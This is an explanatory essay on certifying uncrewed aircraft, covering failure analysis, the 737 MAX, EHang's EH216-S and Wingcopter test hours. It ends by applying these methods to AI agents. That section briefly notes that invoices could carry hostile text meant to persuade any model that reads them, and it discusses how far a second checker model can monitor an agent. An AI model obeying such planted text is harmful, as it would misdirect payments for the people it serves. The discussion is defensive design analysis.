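# How regulators certify systems that have no human operator to fall back on

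## What changes when the pilot leaves the aircraft

In aircraft certification, a government authority decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly. The rules were developed for aircraft with a pilot on board, and many of them rely on that pilot to handle whatever the designers did not. An uncrewed aircraft is one that nobody on board can control. The category includes camera drones of a few kilograms, cargo aeroplanes, and aircraft that carry passengers, such as the Chinese EHang drone. Most approvals so far still require a remote pilot, a person on the ground who commands or supervises the aircraft. Remote pilots see less than a pilot in a cockpit, depend on a control link (the radio or network connection to the aircraft), and in some designs can do little more than end the flight. Authorities therefore need evidence that the aircraft can handle problems by itself, at least for a while.

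*The regulation of unmanned aircraft systems in the European Union* (Truxal and Scott, 2024) traces the first international rule on pilotless aircraft to the Paris Convention of 1919, as amended in 1929. The rule barred an aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" from flying that way over another member state without special authorisation. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, keeps the text almost word for word under the title "pilotless aircraft". The article establishes whose permission a flight abroad needs but contains no test for judging the aircraft itself, so national and regional authorities have had to develop their own.

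### How an aircraft gets approved

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants approval in several parts, and its *Certification* page separates the three that concern the machine. A type certificate means the FAA has found that the design of the aircraft and its parts, including any control station, meets the applicable standards. A manufacturer receives a production certificate once the FAA accepts that its staff, factory and quality system can produce copies that match the design. An airworthiness certificate applies to an individual aircraft and confirms that it matches its approved design, if it has one, and is in a condition for safe operation. Standard airworthiness certificates carry few restrictions, while special ones limit use, often severely. The special certificate that uncrewed aircraft most often hold is the experimental one, which is issued for purposes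 such as research and crew training.

A company that wants to deliver parcels also needs an operational approval, which is permission for a named operator to fly a given kind of mission under stated conditions. The FAA's 2020 policy notice, *Type Certification of Certain Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, describes the type certificate as "only one of several requirements", alongside pilot certification, registration, air traffic authorisation and air carrier certification. Two commenters, the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma and the Commercial Drone Alliance, asked the FAA to include operating permission in the type certificate. The FAA kept them separate but accepted that a type certificate can carry operating limitations, so the design approval can still restrict what an operator may later do. Drones under 55 pounds that fly under the FAA's small-drone rules don't need a type certificate.

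The European Union divides the work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves designs, and national authorities authorise most drone operations. The governing text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which EASA still reproduces in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). It sorts operations into three categories by risk:

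- Open operations need no prior permission. The aircraft weighs under 25 kg, stays within 120 metres of the ground and normally remains in the remote pilot's sight.
- Specific operations need an authorisation from the country where the operator is registered, or a declaration if they fit a standard scenario. The operator submits a risk assessment, and the authorisation cannot pass to anyone else.
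- Certified operations include carrying people, flying over crowds and carrying dangerous goods that could seriously endanger others in an accident. They need a certified aircraft, a certified operator and, "where applicable", a licensed remote pilot.

The words "where applicable" appear to leave room for an operation with no remote pilot to license.

### What the pilot was doing

A pilot's most familiar duty is to look out of the window for other aircraft and keep clear of them. An uncrewed aircraft needs equipment and rules to replace this duty, together called detect and avoid. The rest of the pilot's job is harder to list. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is the fullest attempt. Its panel, drawn from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and universities, reviewed accident and incident reports, interviews, and observations of ordinary airline flights.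 Only one flight in ten ended as the crew had originally planned it and entered it into the flight computer, and adverse weather was a threat on almost 60 percent of flights.

The panel concluded that the aviation system relies on pilots by design. When authorities approve equipment, they sometimes accept a less precise or less thoroughly assured device because they assume a pilot will check it. For instance, some of the holding patterns stored in navigation databases are wrong, and the crew has to catch the error.

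Pilots also improvise. Near Perth in 2005, software on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 fed the autopilot and flight computer with readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the manuals gave the crew no specific instructions for the upset that followed. At Heathrow in 2008, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost thrust on final approach, and the crew kept the aircraft under control until it hit the ground with its wings level. In 2009, the captain of US Airways flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines. These cases were chosen because the crews succeeded, so they don't show how often improvisation works. They show what a replacement for the pilot would have to handle, most of which nobody could have specified as a function beforehand.

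According to the working group, crews had to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. The figure comes from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on scheduled services. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), written for the FAA, repeats the figure and cites a 2017 update of the same research. Some of these malfunctions may be minor faults that the crew can resolve with a checklist, so the figure doesn't measure how often crews prevented a crash.

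*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), presents a NASA team's calculation based on the 20 percent figure. The team calculated that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. The 20 percent figure is usable, but this ratio is not. Worldwide jet data for 2007 to 2016 show about 629,000 successful flights per accident. Twenty percent of that is about 126,000, and reaching 157,000 requires the unstated assumption that human error contributes to four accidents in five. The calculation also treats every managed malfunction as a flight that the pilot saved, which the audits cannot establish. The union has an interest in the result and printed the article beside its own case for keeping two pilots in every airliner.

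Pilots also make errors. The working group found manual handling errors in over 60 percent of the accident reports it reviewed. In roughly a quarter of the accidents the crew were overconfident in the automation, and in more than half they were out of the control loop and unprepared to take over. Removing the pilot therefore removes a source of error as well as a means of correcting problems. Accident records cannot show the net effect on safety because, as the group complained, hardly anyone records the occasions when a pilot prevented an accident.

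### The pilot inside the failure analysis

The least visible part of the pilot's role is in the safety analysis done before certification. Designers list the ways each system can fail, rate each failure by its consequences, and show that it is rare enough for its rating. The ratings range from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic. A catastrophic failure is one expected to cause deaths or the loss of the aircraft. A failure that would otherwise destroy the aircraft can get a milder rating if analysts assume the pilot will step in.

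In *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements*, a white paper from the standards body ASTM, Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) describe a failure that analysts rate as minor because a pilot can correct it, with an allowed probability of 10⁻³ (by convention, per hour of flight). Without the pilot, the same failure becomes catastrophic in the worst case, and its allowed probability drops to 10⁻⁷. The part then has to be ten thousand times more reliable, or something else has to catch the failure. Cook, Dietrich and colleagues use this example to argue against a proposal to tighten every target tenfold for uncrewed aircraft, such as from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ for catastrophic failures. They argue that honest reclassification already tightens the targets where the pilot had been correcting failures. That seems right, provided that the analysts know which ratings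 relied on a pilot and whether the pilot would have done what they assumed.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of getting the second part wrong. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots countered the movement with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed again five seconds later. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. On both flights, the left sensor read far too high.

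The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the certification work in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019. Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. Four assumptions about the crew supported its assessment:

- They would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with ordinary use of the controls, without a special procedure.
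- Doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to trim away the extra force on the control column.
- They would follow the emergency steps that they had memorised.

Boeing told investigators that it used these assumptions on all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

Boeing had checked the rating with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser movement and left out the sensor fault that might cause it. The test pilots felt the control column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn. They did not get the stall warning that shakes the column, or the alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The pilots on the real flights faced all of these together.

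Three crews met the real fault, and each handled it differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, and, when the problem returned, switched it off again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The crew of flight 610 countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes but did not manage to counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed electric trim working again, followed by one more automatic nose-down movement.

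None of the three responses matched what Boeing had assumed. The NTSB's report focused on the method for predicting how pilots will respond. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in a press release that the report does not analyse the actions of the pilots in the two accidents. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop validated ways of testing assumptions about pilots. It pointed out that a joint FAA-industry study had already noted in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a given design.

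The fallback (whatever takes over when normal control fails) was in this case a person whose reliability nobody had measured under the actual failure. Moving that person to the ground does not solve the problem. If an analysis counts on a remote pilot to respond, the applicant needs evidence of how remote pilots respond when working with screens and link delays. One advantage of an automatic fallback is that engineers can trigger the complete fault as many times as they like and observe the result.

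### Four arrangements that "pilotless" covers

US law defines an unmanned aircraft as one operated "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft". The definition leaves open what anyone on the ground can do. EU law covers aircraft with no pilot on board, whether they operate autonomously or are piloted remotely, and Truxal and Scott note that other people may be inside. At least four arrangements fit these definitions.

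| Who remains | What that person can do | Autonomous operation in EU law? |
|---|---|---|
| A remote pilot flying | Steers the aircraft through the control link | No |
| A remote pilot supervising | Watches one or more aircraft follow a programmed route, and can change it or take over | No; this is automatic operation |
| A person who can only stop the flight | Orders a landing or cuts the motors, but cannot steer | Unclear |
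| Nobody able to intervene | Nothing once the flight has begun | Yes |

The European Commission defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". This definition does not depend on the aircraft's intelligence, so a crude machine with no radio receiver would qualify, while a very capable one with a working control link would not. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*, written for the public, instead defines an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to fly safely without a pilot's intervention, even in unforeseen emergencies. A company that advertises an "autonomous" aircraft may therefore mean either that a pilot cannot intervene or that the aircraft can fly safely without a pilot's intervention.

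Losing the control link does not make a flight legally autonomous. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* classes a drone's automatic return home after a lost link as a pre-programmed emergency procedure. Nobody can intervene during the return, though, so any aircraft with a control link still needs some ability to fly without human input, whatever its legal label.

The stop-only arrangement fits the definition awkwardly because the definition sets no minimum for what a remote pilot must be able to do. On a literal reading, a single command to land counts as intervention, so the operation is not autonomous. But a remote pilot who can only order a landing cannot steer around another aircraft or pick a better field, and lacks most of the abilities the working group credited to pilots.

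Under EU law, the pilot's duties still apply when a drone flies without a pilot. In the specific category, the operator must name a remote pilot for each flight or, for autonomous operations, make sure that the pilot's tasks are "properly allocated" through all phases of flight. Those tasks include checking before the flight that the aircraft is in a safe condition, avoiding any collision risk with crewed aircraft, and discontinuing a flight that may endanger people or property. The regulation lets the operator's procedures determine who or what performs each task. The open category has no such provision for autonomous operations, and its rules require the remote pilot to be able to keep control except when the link fails. Aviation Today reported in 2020 that EASA's proposed standard for certifying the design of drones of up to 600 kg covered both remotely piloted and autonomous operation,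 but excluded aircraft meant to carry people.

### Two legal routes to a type certificate

An applicant with an uncrewed design faces standards that refer repeatedly to a "pilot" and "flightcrew". One option is to keep the standards and ask what each was for. Cook and colleagues argue for doing this with Part 23, the US standards for smaller aeroplanes. Since 2017 the top level of Part 23 has stated outcomes, such as protecting occupants in an emergency landing, and has left applicants to propose how they will meet each one and prove they have done so. Cook and colleagues sorted the Part 23 requirements that mention or imply a crew. About 41 percent concern the exchange of information and control between crew and aircraft, and about 22 percent concern aerodynamics. The rest cover areas such as structure, system design, predictable performance and emergencies on board.

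Many rules that assume a pilot on board are easy to adapt. A rule that landing must not demand exceptional piloting skill becomes a rule that the aircraft must land within its published distance every time, which the applicant can show with analysis and flight tests. A fire extinguisher within the pilot's reach becomes automatic detection and suppression. The requirement to give the crew the information they need for their duties applies to the ground station instead, or no longer applies if the crew has no duties left. The hazard behind each rule is the same wherever the human sits, so discarding a rule because it contains a word like "pilot" would also discard lessons from accidents. According to the paper, the existing rules can cover a wide variety of uncrewed aircraft without new rulemaking, in some cases with special conditions.

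Most of them work for companies that would benefit, including Joby Aviation, Reliable Robotics, Wisk and Northrop Grumman, though one is from NASA. Without a pilot, the applicant must list every function the aircraft now has to perform and show that the list is complete. They acknowledge that this is the weak point, because no industry guidelines yet deal with the number of combinations that a real operating environment can produce. Rereading a rule for its purpose recovers the duties that someone wrote down, but it would miss what the crews at Perth and Heathrow improvised.

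The other route is to write criteria for the particular design. US rules have allowed this since 1987 for "special classes" of aircraft that no existing standard fits. The FAA applied the procedure to uncrewed aircraft in its 2020 policy. For each applicant, it selects the parts of existing standards that suit the design, or sets other criteria that it finds give an equivalent level of safety. It publishes the criteria for public comment before making them final. The FAA expected some applicants to show compliance largely by flying the whole aircraft for a set number of hours. Uncrewed aeroplanes and helicopters that suit the existing standards can still be certified under them.

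The special-class policy covers only aircraft with no occupants. One commenter argued that uncrewed aircraft carrying people should go through the same process as crewed aircraft. The FAA agreed and left the certification of uncrewed aircraft with occupants to later policy or rulemaking. Excluding these aircraft makes the problem much easier, because a drone with nobody inside can crash in an empty field without hurting anyone.

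Writing criteria for one design at a time has drawbacks. The regulator must decide each time which hazards matter, and trade-secrets law stops it from publishing the details of the design, so outsiders must comment on the criteria with only a general description of the aircraft. The pilots' union asked for the policy to expire after two years. The FAA refused because it could not predict when general standards would be ready.

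### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools without a person approving each step. The arrangements in the table apply fairly directly to an agent that moves a company's money or renews patients' prescriptions. A person may direct the agent's actions, watch and take over if necessary, have only an off switch, or have no means of intervening. An approval would mean little unless the regulator specified which arrangement it covered.

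Other parts of drone certification carry over less well to AI agents. Agents have no counterpart to Part 23, whose rules were shaped by decades of accidents, so a regulator would start from something closer to the special-class route. A drone also usually has a safe state in which it can do no further harm, such as being on the ground with its motors off, but an agent that stops halfway through a set of payments may leave things worse than if it had finished. Aviation authorities have accepted several kinds of evidence in place of the pilot, including failure analysis, test hours, operating limits and service records. Which of these could support approving an AI agent to do high-stakes work alone?

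## Failure analysis: showing that no single fault is catastrophic

Before an aircraft enters service, its maker has to show what would happen if each part of it broke. In the early years of aviation, authorities relied on a test in which the maker assumed that one component failed during the flight, however reliable it was, and showed that the result was not catastrophic. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) retains this test for large aeroplanes. Designers later gave more safety-critical functions to complex systems, which made it harder to judge whether those systems had enough backup. In 1982 the FAA began assigning probabilities to failures as well. Under the current guidance, no single failure may be catastrophic, and a catastrophic combination of failures is acceptable only if the maker shows that it is rare enough.

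### Severity grades and probability targets

The analyst starts from what the aircraft does, such as holding its height or keeping its rotors turning, and asks what would follow if each function stopped or went wrong. Each answer is a failure condition. The cause doesn't matter yet: losing control of height is one failure condition, whether a sensor, a wire or a computer is to blame. The analyst then grades each condition by its effects. Apart from failures with no effect on safety, the FAA uses four grades:

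- Minor: a slight loss of safety margin, or a little extra work for the crew, such as a routine change of flight plan.
- Major: a significant loss of margin or a significant increase in workload, possibly with injuries.
- Hazardous: a large loss of margin, a workload so heavy that nobody can rely on the crew to do their tasks properly, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew.
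- Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025), which covers high-risk drones with nobody on board, keeps these grades but replaces the cockpit crew with the remote crew. It also moves two boundaries, so that a failure is catastrophic if it is expected to cause even one death, and hazardous if the aircraft is lost without killing anyone.

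Each grade of failure has a maximum permitted frequency. A major failure must be "remote", meaning it may happen several times across a fleet but probably not to any one aircraft. A hazardous failure must be "extremely remote", meaning it may happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning nobody expects it to happen to any aircraft of that type. The table gives the customary numbers for large aeroplanes beside EASA's for drones. SAIL is the six-step scale on which European authorities rate the risk of a planned drone operation, with VI the highest.

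| Grade of failure | Large aeroplanes, per flight hour | Drones, SAIL VI | Drones, SAIL V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a short calculation. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divides the goal among them. But 100 is a round number rather than a count. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could meet the target for each one and still have ten times as many accidents as the overall goal allows. Nobody could check the result by flying either, since 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need more than three centuries to reach a billion hours.

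EASA's *Proposed Special Condition for Light UAS* (2020) derived the high-risk targets from a forecast of drone traffic over an average European city in 2035. The targets were meant to ensure that bystanders would face no more risk from drones than from air taxis.

Medium-risk operations (SAIL IV) face looser requirements. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2024) allows about one loss of control per 10,000 hours from all causes, and about one per 100,000 from technical failures. It generally grades a crash as hazardous, because no more than one loss of control in 100 is expected to kill anyone. The applicant can make a qualitative argument and needs to calculate only if that argument is inconclusive. EASA can tolerate more failures here because the drone flies where it is unlikely to hit anyone.

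### Fault trees and shared causes

Once the failure conditions have been graded, the analyst draws a fault tree, a diagram used to work backwards from one condition to its possible causes. The analyst adds the probabilities of faults that could each cause the condition alone, and multiplies the probabilities of faults that must occur together, if they are independent.

A drone might have two flight-control channels, either of which can fly it alone. If each fails once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour) and the failures are independent, the probability of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, which just meets the catastrophic target for SAIL VI.

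Suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, such as a shared power supply. This common-cause failure needs its own branch in the tree, with a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶. The total is now about one in a million, a hundred times higher than before and ten times too high even for SAIL V. A third channel on the same power supply would barely change the total. To get the shared branch down to 10⁻⁸, the designer would have to cut the shared fraction from one failure in 100 to one in 10,000. Measuring a fraction that small would take at least 10,000 failures, or 100 million hours of operation by one channel.

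Applicants therefore have to show independence mostly by inspecting the design, and both the FAA and EASA put the burden of proof on them. Any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic. For medium-risk drones, EASA asks applicants to check at least for common hardware, common software, a common power source, and shared data or services such as satellite navigation. Hail, ice, or a repeated maintenance mistake can also affect both channels.

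Hidden failures can also make the calculation wrong. The figure of 10⁻⁸ is correct only if both channels work at the start of the hour. If the backup can fail unnoticed and a technician checks it only every 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed when the other channel fails averages 0.5 percent. The probability of losing both channels then rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, fifty times the original figure. EASA calls periodic checks an undesirable way to find such failures and prefers equipment that reports its own faults.

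An analysis may still rely on the remote crew. EASA gives credit for a correct human response if the applicant shows that the crew would notice the failure, have time to deal with it and need no exceptional skill. The evidence must cover the information on the crew's screens, their reaction time and their training. The FAA's 2024 guidance for large aeroplanes also implements an instruction from Congress, in a 2020 law, that emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

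The older guidance lists crew procedures as one way to make a design safe, and EASA's drone version also accepts "automated corrective action". But an automatic fallback can itself fail, so replacing a person with one adds failures to analyse. A parachute that opens in normal flight brings the aircraft down, and EASA tells high-risk applicants to treat the accidental triggering of a flight termination system as catastrophic. The same classification applies to a fault that both crashes the drone and disables its parachute.

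### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail from wear, but software doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program may have no effect for years and then cause trouble every time a particular combination of inputs occurs, so how often it does so depends on conditions outside the program. If both channels run the same program on the same inputs, the mistake will affect both at once. Aviation rules therefore distinguish an error, such as a wrong requirement or a coding mistake, from the failure it may cause.

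Testing every case would be enough for a simple device. EASA accepts that this is impractical or impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all the states they might enter. It asks instead for development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors during development. The usual standard for software is DO-178C. Developers write requirements for the program, trace every requirement to code and every piece of code back to a requirement, then review and test the results. They also measure how much of the code the tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce each outcome of every decision, and at level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome.

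The software's assurance level depends on the worst failure to which it could contribute. For high-risk drones, the level is D for major failures, C for hazardous ones and B for catastrophic ones. Large aeroplanes need one level higher in each case. If a catastrophe on a drone would require two independent items to fail, the applicant can develop each to level C instead of B, which requires less checking. If the items are not independent, a single fault could disable both, and both will have been checked too little.

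EASA's table pairs level B with a probability of 10⁻⁷ because more scrutiny should leave fewer errors. That is reasonable, but no formula converts the level into the probability, and the numerical match is unproven. Careful coding also can't fix a bad requirement. On both 737 MAX accident flights, for example, MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do.

Trained software fits the process badly because engineers cannot trace a particular number inside a neural network to a written requirement. EASA excludes AI from both its medium-risk and high-risk guidance and warns that AI may need a separate demonstration, which learning assurance is meant to provide.

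### The EHang EH216-S

China has taken this method furthest for an aircraft with passengers and no pilot on board. The EH216-S is an electric two-seater with 16 rotors and a maximum take-off weight below 650 kg. No existing airworthiness standard fitted it, so the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issued special conditions for this one design in February 2022. *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022), a paper China presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives them in English.

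A remote crew remains on the ground. Its members choose the flight plan, monitor the aircraft, talk to the passengers and can fly it by direct command. The passengers can call the crew. Six of the conditions divide the work between the crew and the machine:

- F010 requires every catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable and never to result from a single failure. Hazardous conditions must be extremely remote, and major ones remote.
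- F015 concerns containment. No "possible failure" of the aircraft's system, or of an outside system that supports it, should take the aircraft beyond its intended area of operation.
- F020 requires the aircraft to stay within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads that it can safely handle, in every stage of flight.
- F060 requires the flight-control system to complete the planned route without depending on the control link. If the aircraft has several flight-control systems, a partial failure must not stop the working ones from doing their job.
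- J035 requires the aircraft to fly its plan autonomously. In the EU's legal terms this would be automatic flight, since the crew can still intervene.
- J040 covers manual flight and restricts the crew's commands to those that keep the aircraft within its envelope.

In a conventional cockpit, the pilot is the last resort when automation fails. Under F060 and J040, the aircraft must instead manage without the crew, including after a lost link, and its software can refuse a command that would take it outside safe limits. An error in this envelope protection could block a correct command from the crew, so the protection itself has to meet the safety goals in F010. A further condition on propulsion requires the applicant to show that the failure of one unit would not require the remote crew to act immediately to keep the others running. The designer therefore cannot rely on fast human reactions,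 which removes much of the uncertainty about how people respond to alarms.

F010 closely matches the wording of the high-risk requirement that EASA proposed in July 2020, but EASA's condition excludes aircraft that carry people. Under EASA's condition, a designer can sometimes reduce a crash from catastrophic to hazardous by keeping people away from the landing area. With two people in the EH216-S's cabin, almost any uncontrolled crash could kill, wherever it happened, so more of its failure conditions should be graded catastrophic.

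The containment rules also differ. EASA requires that no "probable" failure take a drone outside its operational volume. Where the surrounding area carries much higher risk, it also limits departures from that volume to one in 10,000 hours and requires that no single failure take the drone beyond a further buffer. China's wording, "any possible failure", is stricter, but no designer could meet it literally, and the English may be a loose translation of "probable".

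### What China has published, and where the aircraft stands

The public special conditions set criteria but contain no results. F010 gives no number for "extremely improbable", so an outsider can't tell whether the CAAC applied 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁹ or something else. Another condition, A010, lets the applicant show compliance by any method the CAAC approves. EASA has published its numbers and accepted methods for drones. Neither the CAAC nor EHang appears to have published the EH216-S's list of failure conditions, its fault trees, its analysis of common causes or the development level of its software.

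EHang's *Airworthiness Certification Process* lists dates but no test data. EHang applied in December 2020, began the verification phase in October 2022, completed the certification flights in August 2023 and received the type certificate that October. It received a production certificate in March 2024. The aircraft also has a standard airworthiness certificate, and in March 2025 its operators received approval to fly passengers. These dates show that the CAAC was satisfied, but outsiders can't use them to check why.

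In Yan's *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026), an EHang executive cites the aircraft's 16 rotors as redundancy. They protect well against the failure of one motor, but not against a software error that affects all 16. The special conditions address some shared causes of failure, for example by requiring that a fire in one battery system not cut off the supply from another. How EHang met that requirement has not been published.

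Public ticket sales have not begun. Dawan News's *科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026) described trial flights in Hefei in August 2026 for invited customers and journalists on a sightseeing loop. A director of the operator, Hey Airlines, told the outlet that an airworthiness certificate shows that the product meets its design targets, but that safe operation also depends on people, surroundings and management. He attributed the delay in ticket sales to the operator's own caution.

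EHang's chief executive gave another reason, according to Wu (2026) in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, a report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. He said approval for commercial service in Hefei had slipped because regulators grew more cautious after a serious accident in June involving an unrelated piloted light aircraft. EHang withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls the delay indefinite, and AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reported on 1 December that nobody had bought a ticket for an electric air taxi that year.

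The flight totals are hard to reconcile. Dawan News reported more than 3,000 flights in Hefei and Guangzhou combined in early August, while an executive quoted by Yan in September said there had been more than 5,000 in Hefei alone. EHang puts the total for the whole EH216 series at nearly 100,000. Even that is far too few to confirm a failure rate of one per 10 million hours, so the safety case for the rarest failures still depends on the unpublished analysis.

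### Listing the failures of an AI agent

Some failure conditions are easy to list for an agent that pays a company's suppliers: it could pay the wrong account, pay twice, pay too much, miss a deadline or reveal bank details. Someone would have to write new severity grades, because aviation's top grade is defined by deaths. The top grade for a payment agent might be a loss that the company cannot recover or survive.

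The list stays manageable because this agent can do only one kind of thing. With a web browser and the ability to run its own code, the same model could do almost anything a person can do at a computer, and no analyst could show that the list was complete. EASA tells drone applicants to derive their functions from sources that include the concept of operations. For an agent, that document would have to specify the tools, accounts and permissions, and the regulator would have to treat a new tool as a change to the design.

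The fault tree soon reaches an entry such as "the model chooses the wrong account", which can't be broken down into physical parts with known failure rates. A developer can measure how often the model errs on a sample of invoices, but the rate will change with the invoices, and fraudsters will change them on purpose. Aviation's method mostly excludes malicious acts. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage, and EASA handles cybersecurity in a separate assessment. An agent that reads messages from strangers receives hostile input in ordinary work, so an analysis that left it out would be of little use.

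The single-failure rule carries over much better because it requires no probability estimate. The analyst assumes that the model makes the most harmful decision its permissions allow, and asks what would stop it. If nothing would, the design fails. An ordinary program outside the model could enforce a spending limit, accept only approved accounts and hold large transfers for a day. Similarly, under EASA's medium-risk guidance, software whose error could cause a loss of control needs no development assurance of its own if another item can prevent that loss.

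Such a program can catch only what a rule can express. It would stop a transfer to an unknown account but allow payment of a false invoice from an approved supplier if the amount was within the limit. Recognising the false invoice takes judgement, so developers may want a second AI model to check the first.

### Whether a second model counts as independent

Suppose an agent gets one payment in 100 wrong and a checking model misses one error in 100. If their mistakes are independent, one payment in 10,000 is wrong and goes through anyway. If whatever misleads the agent also misleads the checker half the time, about one payment in 200 does. The benefit of the checker depends almost entirely on how often both fail on the same payment, just as the benefit of a second flight-control channel depended on how often both channels failed together.

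*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Some pairs had an obvious connection, such as two Llama models, one built on a model related to the other, but other pairs did not. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions in one collection of tests, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A company that bought its agent from one supplier and its checker from the other would have had no obvious reason to suspect a shared cause.

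The study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a second model may add less protection than its own accuracy suggests. A pair of more accurate models is not necessarily less safe, though, because better models make fewer mistakes in total.

More recent results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The 87 percent figure needs careful interpretation because a test with few options produces some agreement by chance. A fault tree also requires the rate at which the models are wrong together, whichever options they choose.

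The same study allows a rough estimate of that. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so all of them were wrong on the other 1.6 percent. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about three-quarters of the time for all 15 to fail together at that rate, and these models were wrong far less often. A few of the questions may have been faulty, but a faulty question is also a shared cause of failure, and real paperwork contains mistakes too.

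Both studies tested models on answering questions, which is a different task from checking a proposed action. A checker might notice a wrong account number that it could have produced itself, particularly if it has the supplier's records and the agent did not. It could also be easier to fool if a fraudulent invoice contains text written to persuade any model that reads it. Using a checker with a different brand name does not settle either point. Under aviation's rule, the two models count as one component until the applicant shows otherwise. To do that, the applicant would have to disclose any base model, training data and inputs the two models share, and test how often the checker approves errors that the agent actually made in the intended work.

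## Test flights: counting hours without a failure

For low-risk drones, US applicants can replace most of the failure analysis with durability and reliability testing, in which the whole aircraft must complete an agreed number of flight hours without a disqualifying failure. The FAA's final criteria for the Wingcopter 198, published in the Federal Register in March 2022, illustrate the method.

The Wingcopter 198 is a German electric delivery drone that weighs up to 53 pounds, takes off vertically and cruises at up to 70 knots. It would carry parcels over people, at 400 feet or lower and out of its remote pilot's sight. The pilot may supervise up to 20 aircraft but is responsible for each flight and must be able to re-route a drone or bring it down safely, so the tests cover an aircraft that still has a human fallback.

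### How the planned use sets the hours

The applicant begins with a concept of operations that covers the type of work, the weather, staff duties, the ground equipment, the control link and the places where the drone will fly. After a request from ALPA, the FAA added that the description must be detailed enough to determine the extent of testing and the operating limits. The limits go on the type certificate's data sheet and into the flight manual, so an operator may not fly the drone in conditions that the tests did not cover.

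The criteria do not set a number of flight hours. The FAA offers only an example, in which an aircraft doing farm work in the countryside needs fewer hours than the same aircraft delivering parcels in a city. It settles the number with each applicant when they agree on a means of compliance. One commenter called the relation between hours and environment one of the most fundamental requirements and asked the FAA to explain it so that all applicants would be treated equally, but the FAA did not provide a formula.

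It did explain why it had dropped its 2020 proposal to tie the testing to the maximum population density under the drone. Population density measures how many people live in an area, which may differ from how many are there when the drone flies over. A route through a city can follow a greenway where few people walk. An industrial district with hardly any residents may be crowded during working hours.

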